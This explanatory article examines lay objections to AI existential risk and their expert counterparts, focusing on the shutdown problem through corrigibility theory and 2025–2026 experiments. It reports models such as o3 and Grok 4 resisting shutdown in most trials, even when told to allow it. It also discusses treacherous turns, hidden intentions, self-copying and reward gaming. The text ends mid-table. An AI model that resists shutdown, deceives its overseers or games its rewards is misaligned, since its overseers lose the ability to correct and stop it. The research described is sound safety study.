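# Lay objections to AI risk that have serious expert counterparts

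## The short argument for AI catastrophe and the objections it meets

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Researchers describe two main routes to that outcome. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates accidents and misuse, such as AI-assisted design of a lethal pathogen, from AI systems pursuing goals that clash with human interests. It treats the second as the more prominent concern in the literature.

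People who worry about that clash often explain it to newcomers in a minute or two, and the newcomers often reply just as fast that someone can unplug the AI, that it is only autocomplete, or that it learned from us and will be kind. A lay objection is a reply like these, which people commonly give on first hearing the argument and without technical support. Advocates have a stock reply, meaning a brief, reusable answer, to most lay objections. But some lay objections resemble positions that specialists defend with models and experiments, and a stock reply that satisfies the newcomer may not answer the specialist.

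### The argument in five premises

Writers have cut the argument to very different lengths. The most compressed version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose thesis *IABIED Book Review* quotes from their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use two premises (AI will become extremely powerful; if it does, it will destroy humanity). Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, uses four, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six. Five are enough to keep apart the points at which the common objections come in:

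1. **Capability.** Companies will build AI systems more capable than people at most tasks that bring economic or military power.
2. **Agency.** Some of these systems will pursue goals, making plans and acting on them in the world.
3. **Misalignment.** Developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend, so some systems will have other goals.
4. **Failed correction.** People will not find and fix the fault, or stop the system, while they still can.
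5. **Catastrophe.** A highly capable system with unintended goals, which nobody can stop, would disempower or kill humanity.

| Lay objection | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| "It is impossible, or centuries away" | Capability |
| "It only predicts the next word" | Agency |
| "It learned from us, so it will be good" | Misalignment |
| "We can turn it off" | Failed correction |
| "We will fix problems as they appear" | Failed correction |
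| "It would spare us" | Catastrophe |
| "It has no body" | Catastrophe |

A numbered list makes the case for AI catastrophe look more like a proof than its defenders think it is. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical version with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023) supplied one in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, but warned that people actually base their belief on a probabilistic judgement from many lines of evidence. Linch admitted in a comment under *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* to deliberately dropping many expressions of uncertainty from the short version because it reads better without them.

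The uncertainty matters because the probabilities multiply. If each premise is given a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe by this route is the product of all five. *The Basic Case For Doom* does this calculation for its own four steps and, at 50 percent each, gets one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. Five premises at 90 percent each give 59 percent, but lowering just one of them to 10 percent reduces the product to about 7 percent. A strong enough objection to a single premise can therefore greatly reduce the estimate. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, had this structure in mind when he complained that doomsday scenarios need a long run of if-thens, any one of which could fail.

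Cappelen and colleagues use the same structure to question sceptics instead of advocates. They ask which story of survival sceptics believe: that science stalls, that humanity bans the research, that powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or that people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. This is a fair demand, because someone with mild doubts about everything, say 70 percent confidence in each of the five premises, still arrives at a 17 percent chance that civilization ends. Getting below 1 percent requires either strong doubt about one premise or serious doubt about several. In his remark, Shermer points out that the argument depends on a chain of premises, but he doesn't say which one is weak.

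### The terms the debate relies on

Developers of modern AI, in Linch's phrase, grow it and then shape it, rather than writing it line by line like traditional software. The growing produces a **base model**, a language model that has learned from an enormous library of text only to predict text. This makes it a poor helper. Linch suggests that a base model could validly continue a request for help with taxes with a rude brush-off, since plenty of people on the internet answer that way.

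The shaping is **post-training**, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Much of it uses **reinforcement learning**, in which a scoring rule rewards the system's attempts and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule is only a stand-in for what the developers care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) collects some well-known cases where a system scored well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Other researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top when it let go. The system stood the red block on its end and let it fall.

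**Alignment** is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users want. A bad scoring rule can cause misalignment, but it can also occur when the rule is good. Thorstad also describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It did well in training, but in a new environment full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the system learned a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal in other situations.

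"Misaligned" can describe minor faults as well as severe ones. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The short argument requires a far worse system, one that gives so little weight to human disempowerment, or so much to some other goal, that it would accept disempowerment to achieve that goal. Evidence of small misalignments is easy to find, but it supports only a harmless version of the third premise.

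Two more ideas connect unintended goals to disaster. The **orthogonality thesis**, which Nick Bostrom named and stated in *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of taking the risk seriously, gives the example of a self-driving car in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. The car will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. The thesis implies that a very intelligent machine need not be a good one, but it concerns only what is possible in principle and leaves open which goals a given training method will tend to produce.

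**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell's version, on slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) hosts, is that death isn't bad in itself for a machine, but it is hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. Thorstad separates three claims that often travel together under the one name:

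- Certain things, power among them, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue those things.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one above it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The short argument depends on the strongest claim, and the coffee example supports only the weakest.

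### When an expert position is the counterpart of a lay objection

Experts disagree with the short argument in all sorts of ways, and a shared word or a shared mood is not enough to pair an expert with a layperson. An expert position is the counterpart of a lay objection if it meets three conditions:

1. It denies the same premise.
2. It supplies a mechanism or evidence for the denial.
3. It survives the stock reply.

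Someone who responds to the short argument with "They'll run out of electricity first" is denying the capability premise. The stock reply is that companies will build more power stations.

Of four specialists who might seem to support the man, only an economist is a serious counterpart. An environmental scientist has shown that data centers raise household bills, and she may well be right, but she denies no premise of the argument. A retired chip designer agrees with the man but cites only his forty years in the business, so he fails the second condition. A grid engineer has documented a ten-year queue for grid connections, which is real evidence, but the stock reply still works because companies can avoid the queue by putting their own power stations next to their data centers. In the economist's model, each further gain in capability requires ten times as much electricity as the last but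 brings in only twice the revenue, so investors give up well short of human-level AI, no matter how many power stations are built or how quickly.

Her model may still be wrong, but the stock reply doesn't refute it. Advocates need to give her a better reply that examines where she got the figures of ten and two.

The opposite error is to credit the man at the dinner table with the economist's theory. He may have been thinking of his own electricity bill. If so, "they'll build more power stations" fully answered him, and it is unfair to criticize the person who said it for overlooking a model nobody had mentioned. One way to find out is to ask him whether he would drop the objection if the economist's figures were wrong. If he has never heard of the figures, they are not his reason. An advocate is unfair to the economist, in turn, if he rebuts the man's version and then claims to have refuted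 the electricity objection altogether. That treats a "weak man", a real but feeble form of a view, as its best form.

### Who counts as an expert

Four groups have a claim here, and each has critics who deny it.

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems and know how they work, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls many of them the "wrong experts" in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Someone can know everything about cement, he argues, and still be no authority on where to put the emergency exits. He adds that the researchers' salaries, stock options and reputations depend on the technology going ahead. Those interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are bad. Plenty of researchers with the same interests are also worried, and Thorstad notes the sympathy for risk claims in surveys of AI experts.

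Safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. Critics object that many prominent safety researchers do not write code. Yampolskiy answers that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. Critics also suspect these researchers of needing the problem to exist because it pays their wages. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) dismiss this charge in *AI Risk Skepticism* on the ground that humanity would be better off if the field turned out to be unnecessary. Selection is a more serious difficulty, because people tend to enter the field already persuaded by the short argument. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who arrived with no opinion. Yampolskiy defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, by which he chiefly means the consensus of the safety community.

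Philosophers are good at finding the gap between what an argument shows and what it needs to show, as with the three claims inside instrumental convergence, but their evidence can be thin. Thorstad illustrated that language models understand human values by asking GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer, it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. An engineer would answer that a model's chat responses are poor evidence of how it behaves when acting on its own. Arguments for the risk can have weak support too. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel complains that the classic case relies on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments.

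Economists study incentives, costs and the spread of new technology, which affect whether companies will build such systems and how quickly they could change the world. Their data come from earlier technologies, and the dispute is about whether steam engines and computers are any guide to machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list prediction from history among the sceptics' errors.

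So an expert's credentials are a reason to consider a position, but not to accept it. Experts also make weak objections, and the worst ones Russell collected came from well-known AI researchers. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. "Lay" describes the support behind an objection, regardless of who makes it.

### The inventories

Lists of objections are as old as the field. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing discussed the theological objection, the argument from consciousness and several others, including a "heads in the sand" objection that he thought too flimsy to need refuting. The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* answered common doubts for a general audience. Russell's January 2017 slides listed objections under the heading "Reasons not to pay attention", with a one-line reply to each.

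The list that advocates have drawn on most grew out of those slides and appeared in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a chapter called "The Not-So-Great Debate". It sorts replies by what the speaker does with the problem:

- **Denial**: this cannot be a real problem, because of some fact or other.
- **Deflection**: the problem is real, but we should not try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, or because something else matters more, or because it is best not to mention it.
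- **Instant solution**: can't we just do such-and-such?

Someone who denies the argument rejects one of its five premises outright. Someone who offers an instant solution usually rejects the premise about misalignment or the one about failed correction, by proposing an easy fix. Someone who deflects can accept all five premises and still change the subject, so deflections have no counterpart in the sense above, however many experts share them.

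Russell wrote of reasonable objections to the view that badly designed superintelligence would be a serious risk, "I have yet to see such an objection." Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) agreed that the objections deserved contempt, but noted that Russell was defending a much weaker proposition than Bostrom's, roughly that AI will at some point become smarter than people and that maybe we should worry about this. A reply can be sufficient to defend that claim and still fall well short of establishing all five premises. Russell himself allowed that some denials are "more substantial" than wishful thinking, and that some instant solutions come close to the true nature of the problem.

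Yampolskiy's taxonomy is longer and flatter, with 35 named objections in six categories:

| Category | Named objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Something else is more important |
| Technical | 13 | Superintelligence is impossible |
| AI safety | 5 | Safety work cannot be done today |
| Ethical | 4 | Let the smarter beings win |
| Biased | 6 | Safety researchers are non-coders |
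| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems |

Most entries get a reply of a few sentences. Five of the categories are defined by subject, but the "biased" one is defined by the speaker's supposed motive. It includes the claim that most AI researchers are not worried, which is an odd place for it because the claim is true or false whatever the speaker's motive. Yampolskiy's purpose explains much of this, since he wanted to reduce scepticism among AI researchers and took campaigns against climate denial as his model.

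The 2023 survey with Ambartsoumean goes further and sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it has no category for objections that might be right. A footnote to its section "Crux of Time Illusion" cites Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had estimated a 90 percent chance that things go well by default.

Other inventories start from the argument's weak points. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lays out the case premise by premise to list the holes in it. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on Garfinkel, very few sceptical experts had attempted this kind of point-by-point engagement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of inference and groups the chains by theme. For example, it presents six chains from five speakers who expect superintelligent AI to rescue humanity from other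 threats, alongside opposing forecasts.

The older format is still in use. In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the opening page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares promise to answer common questions chapter by chapter and invite readers to send in any that are missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) has separate entries for "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body".

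## "We can turn it off": the off switch as a design problem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". People who say "just unplug it" today are rejecting the short argument's premise that correction fails.

### What the stock replies assume

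*Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes Yampolskiy inviting the objector to turn off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network: "Go ahead, I'll wait." He says nobody can turn off a distributed system, and a superintelligent AI would also be smarter than the person trying.

Comparing AI to a computer virus or Bitcoin assumes that the AI is already running on many machines whose owners can't or won't stop it. A virus is a small program that runs on almost any computer, and Bitcoin survives because thousands of people profit from running it. A model that runs only on specialized chips in its developer's data centers has neither advantage. Models that anyone can download fit the comparison better, but people keep those models running, so the AI doesn't need to resist being turned off.

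Yudkowsky and Soares argue, according to The Spectator, that an artificial superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, leaving people unable to switch it off. This assumes it can copy its files to outside hardware that can run it before anyone notices. A related reply is that the AI would hide its intentions. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that does what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". In that case the switch works, but nobody sees a reason to press it. This reply assumes an AI that understands its situation and plans far ahead, and overseers who can't detect the deception.

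A machine would need a motive to copy itself or hide, and Russell's line that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead describes one. The line is a good answer to people who think a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed in a survival instinct. But it assumes the robot cares about little besides the coffee, or at least about nothing that would make it stop when asked.

Whether an AI would resist shutdown therefore depends mostly on its motive. An AI that didn't mind being shut down would have no reason to copy itself to a server abroad. The expert counterpart of "we can turn it off" is that people can build AI that accepts shutdown, and Yampolskiy's virus example doesn't answer that claim.

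Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* explains why turning off an AI is a design problem. Operators can shut down MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whenever they want, because it doesn't know they can and couldn't prevent it anyway. If an agent knows it can be shut down and is able to interfere, whether it shuts down also depends on what it wants. Engineers could try to build an agent that wants to resist but can't, which Soares and colleagues compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that never wants to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to shut it down as it changes.

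Most people who work on this problem take the short argument seriously. They claim that developers could build such a system, which is a much weaker claim than that developers will. The theory came first, followed by shutdown tests on real models and a proposed law on kill switches.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one decision by a robot and a human. The robot has an action in mind, and U is what that action would be worth to the human. The robot wants U to be high but doesn't know what it is. It has three choices:

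- Act at once, without asking, for a payoff of U.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Announce the action and defer to the human, who either allows it (payoff U) or presses the switch (payoff 0).

A robot that ignores the human can get the average value of U, written E[U], by acting, or 0 by switching off, so its best result is max(E[U], 0). If it defers to a rational human, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

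Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action when U is +10 and blocks it when U is −10. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 points from the human's veto, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

The robot's reason to allow shutdown depends on the human pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning turned the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing about U and would have good reason to prevent such shutdowns.

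Real people are somewhere between the rational human and the lightning. If a supervisor errs with probability e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This is better than acting without asking her only if e is below 0.4, so a supervisor who is wrong a third of the time is still worth consulting.

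The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's chance of being wrong. If the robot assigns probability p to the good case, with p at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
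|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot's incentive to let people switch it off disappears as it becomes certain about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confidently wrong won't let its own engineers switch it off either.

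Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this. Both the original paper and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) find that too much uncertainty makes the robot useless. When the robot and human see different things, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either of them more information can make the robot wait more or wait less.

It isn't obvious how to apply any of this to a language model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) advises against building AI systems on machine-learning models that fail to account for uncertainty, because such systems might disable their own off switch. Standard post-training reduces human judgements to a single learned score, which carries no uncertainty for a human's veto to resolve. Developers can usefully train a model to ask before it acts, but the theorem covers an agent that defers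 because it has calculated the value of the human's answer. Nobody knows whether a trained habit of asking would persist under the same pressures.

### When the machine has learned enough

A robot that wants to satisfy human preferences but doesn't know them can learn them by watching people and reading what they have written, which serves its goal better than deferring forever. Each lesson moves it down a row in the table. Once it has learned all it can, a press of the switch would not settle any doubt it has left, so it no longer has a reason to obey. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede something close to it. In their game the switch is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those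 sources, and then decide for itself.

If the machine has learned the right thing, this is no disaster, because it will do what people want. It is a problem if the machine was wrong from the start about what there was to learn. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), humans celebrate an AI that optimizes their preferences instead of its own, and the AI announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color, though it is uncertain which color that is. Soares and colleagues (2015) described an agent whose goal is the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

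*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative is worth 1. A programmer has a 10 percent chance of getting a sign wrong, which makes the machine count the big loss as a big gain. The faulty machine is still unsure which case it is in, as the theory recommends, but the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5 percent of games it ignores the order to shut down and the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all games. She never gains more than 2 in any game, so she loses on average whatever her strategy.

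Hard-wiring the machine to obey the shutdown order raises her average to +0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey's broader objection is hard to answer. The off-switch game shows why a well-built machine would keep its switch, but that kind of machine needs the switch least. A shutdown button is for when every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having got everything else right.

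### Putting the button into the goal

Soares and colleagues had tried to write obedience into the agent's goal directly. They wanted a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, for an agent that would:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent a press;
- not try to bring one about;
- build other agents only if those obey the button too;
- otherwise do its job.

The simplest idea is to score the agent on its job until the button is pressed, and on shutting down after that. The two scores then have to match almost exactly. If the job is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 20, it has a reason to alarm people into pressing it.

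Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, tops up the agent's score for shutting down so that it always equals the score the agent would expect from carrying on. Soares and colleagues show that their version of it fails in two ways. First, it gives the agent no reason to make the machines it programs obey the button. An agent writing the control software for a fleet of bulldozers won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make them obey, because the added score makes up for whatever goes wrong after the button is pressed.

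The second is that an indifferent agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. On a larger scale, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

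*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had worried that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by doing harm. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this danger is not so serious.

None of these formulas transfers directly to a language model, which has no written utility function for an engineer to edit and nowhere to insert a top-up that changes with every observation. Soares and colleagues called the formulas toy models and didn't expect to install them in real agents. The most useful result is probably the list of five requirements, which people still use to check new proposals.

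### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

Thornley looks for the properties that make an agent interfere with its shutdown button, hoping that one of them can be dropped. The first of his three theorems assumes six conditions, most of which look harmless. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. An agent that meets all six will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome without the press, and to cause the press whenever it prefers the outcome with it.

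The second theorem makes it unlikely that an agent will have no preference either way. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairings of a short run with a long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must then prefer four in a long run to three in a short one, so it has a reason to make the run longer. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings, and in the rest it prefers one run to the other.

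According to the third theorem, a more patient agent will sacrifice more now to tamper with the button later. Patience is also a large part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley's proposed solution is to give up completeness, the assumption that the agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone who can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo usually still can't decide if the Oslo employer adds ten euros to the salary. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra ten euros would decide it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preference gaps of this kind between runs of different lengths, while keeping firm preferences among runs of the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent is neutral about when it shuts down, so it won't give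 anything up to delay shutdown.

Of these proposals, Thornley's has come closest to a training method. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so that the agent learns to vary the length at random while doing well within each run. It applies this reward to language models and to small reinforcement-learning agents. The small agents move around a grid collecting coins, and some squares hold a button that delays shutdown. They learned to be almost perfectly neutral about the button and to collect almost as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

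Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much reward. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent steps on a button. An ordinary agent steps on the button and collects more coins. A neutral agent does so only about half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues know about this drawback. A defender could add that we want an agent to pass up a thousand coins rather than interfere with its own shutdown. For a language model, the harder question is whether neutrality learned on small tasks, where the length of a run matters little, would hold in a month-long project where it matters a great deal.

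### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps complete preferences and ranks the agent's aims instead. He splits the reward into five parts: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the agent cannot make up for disobedience by succeeding elsewhere.

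Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet his condition for deference if the task reward can't go above 1 or below −1. An agent that acts without permission, when it could have waited, drops from +1 to −1 on deference and loses 20 points. It can gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, and it gains nothing on the off switch, where waiting already gets the maximum score. These gains total at most 19, so the agent waits. This result depends heavily on the cap on the task reward, which means that even a cure for cancer could never add more than 2 points.

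Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, this agent doesn't have to be uncertain to defer, and it defers even to a human who makes mistakes. To conclude that deferring also does good, Nayebi assumes that the human presses the switch whenever she should expect the action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average.

He also proves that small errors in the learned rewards do limited damage. For a single decision, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error. Over many decisions, the agent might disobey now for the sake of rewards in later rounds, so he has to assume that each safety margin is bigger than anything those rounds could bring. This is a very demanding assumption. Let γ be the value of a reward one round ahead as a fraction of the same reward now, and S the largest total that the five parts can add up to in one round. Each margin must then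 exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). The margin behind the fourth aim can't exceed that aim's own weight, which is less than a quarter of S, so γ must be below one ninth.

An agent that cares nine times as much about this step as about the next would be hopeless at any task that takes a week. This is Thornley's conflict between patience and shutdownability in another form. At that level of impatience, Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round, so it soon becomes too high to rule anything out. Yampolskiy made the general point in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), saying that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails.

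Nayebi also proves that if someone may have tampered with an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever turn against its overseers, although auditors can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

Nayebi suggests a training signal for each of the five parts, so a developer could start training a language model on them now. For example, the signal for deference would be the probability that the model produces the token that ends its output, and the signal for truthfulness would come from automated fact-checking. But his proofs require each learned score to be nearly right in every possible situation, and testers can only measure the error in situations they have thought of. The signals are also rough, since a model that readily ends its message may still have left a program running on another server.

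Researchers don't have to choose between these ideas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats all three together. "Non-Archimedean" is the mathematical term for aims ranked so strictly that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one.

### Is shutdown hard in the first place?

Most of this research assumes that agents will resist shutdown unless someone prevents it. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this for the cases that matter, so his view is closer to that of the person who says "just unplug it" than the off-switch designers' view is. The short argument requires agents that resist when people ask them to stop, even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. Surviving helps an agent achieve a great many goals, but human extinction would help with far fewer. An agent that fetches coffee, for example, needs someone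 alive to drink it.

He accepts Thornley's first theorem but thinks it leaves out the effect of a human's request to stop. His dog would rather eat a disgusting thing it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running, other things being equal, but prefer to stop once a human asks. The request is also evidence, because people who urgently want to stop a machine may have noticed something the machine hasn't detected.

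Other theorems count possible reward functions. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training fixes what an agent values in situations it has met, and that every possibility is equally likely in other situations. Most of those possibilities favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that learning carries over to unfamiliar cases. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. Thorstad makes a similar objection to a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He argues that we can infer little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements of them.

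Thorstad is right that the theorems don't get to catastrophe on their own. But the dog in his example drops what it is holding when told to because it cares, in its way, what he wants. Carey's faulty machine carries on after the same order because it is wrong about what people want in the first place. Thorstad grants that an agent with little concern for human preferences would ignore the request, and says that advocates must argue for expecting such an agent. That demand is reasonable in a philosophy journal, but a company deciding whether to switch on a very capable system needs some assurance that the system will stop, and a gap in the proof that it won't provides little. The disagreement is about how much weight a trained system gives to being told to stop, and we can find that out only by telling trained systems to stop and seeing whether they do.

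## Whether today's models accept being switched off

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models easy maths problems to solve one at a time on a computer. Partway through, each model received a notice that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model could request it anyway and leave the job unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on, which researchers call shutdown resistance. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, resisted in 79 of 100 trials.

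An advocate who quotes that number to someone who says "just unplug it" answers only part of the objection. "We can turn it off" combines three claims: that a model won't try to prevent a shutdown, that it would fail if it tried, and that people would choose to shut it down in time. The 79 trials concern only the first claim, and in those trials nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown.

### How much the wording matters

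Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, January 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention shutdown. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In Palisade's early tests, by contrast, Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted.

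When the researchers then told the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if it hadn't finished the task lowered the rate to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

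Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers who build a product on a model put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This was unexpected, because OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. Despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, some models resisted shutdown up to 97 percent of the time, which is higher than the range for the three leading models with no instruction.

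Palisade also tried telling models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again if it was shut down. Every model tested this way resisted shutdown more. That looks like a wish to survive, but Palisade thought the claim was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers the more mundane explanation that the models didn't know which of two orders took priority. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure. They counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem. If it looked around first and then complied, they counted that as a failure.

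With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied 7 percent of the time, although many of the failures were harmless, such as trying to hand in its answers early. When the researchers warned Gemini that it might be shut down and told it to allow this, compliance rose to 84 percent. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the way to comply was to keep asking for problems, it complied in all 1,000 trials.

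It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied every time over 500 trials each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

Gemini's written reasoning fits this account. In the failures that remained after the warning, the reasoning cited a need to finish the task or at least save progress. In 89 percent of them, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. One of the researchers compared Gemini to someone in an escape room who reaches for a key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game early. Most people would assume the voice was part of the game.

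A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot then ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, with 100 trials for each prompt wording. Palisade's prompt produced resistance in about 15 percent of trials, compared with the 23.4 percent Palisade had reported. A prompt in DeepMind's style produced no resistance.

| Model | Tested by | Instruction about shutdown | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Palisade, early tests | None | 79% |
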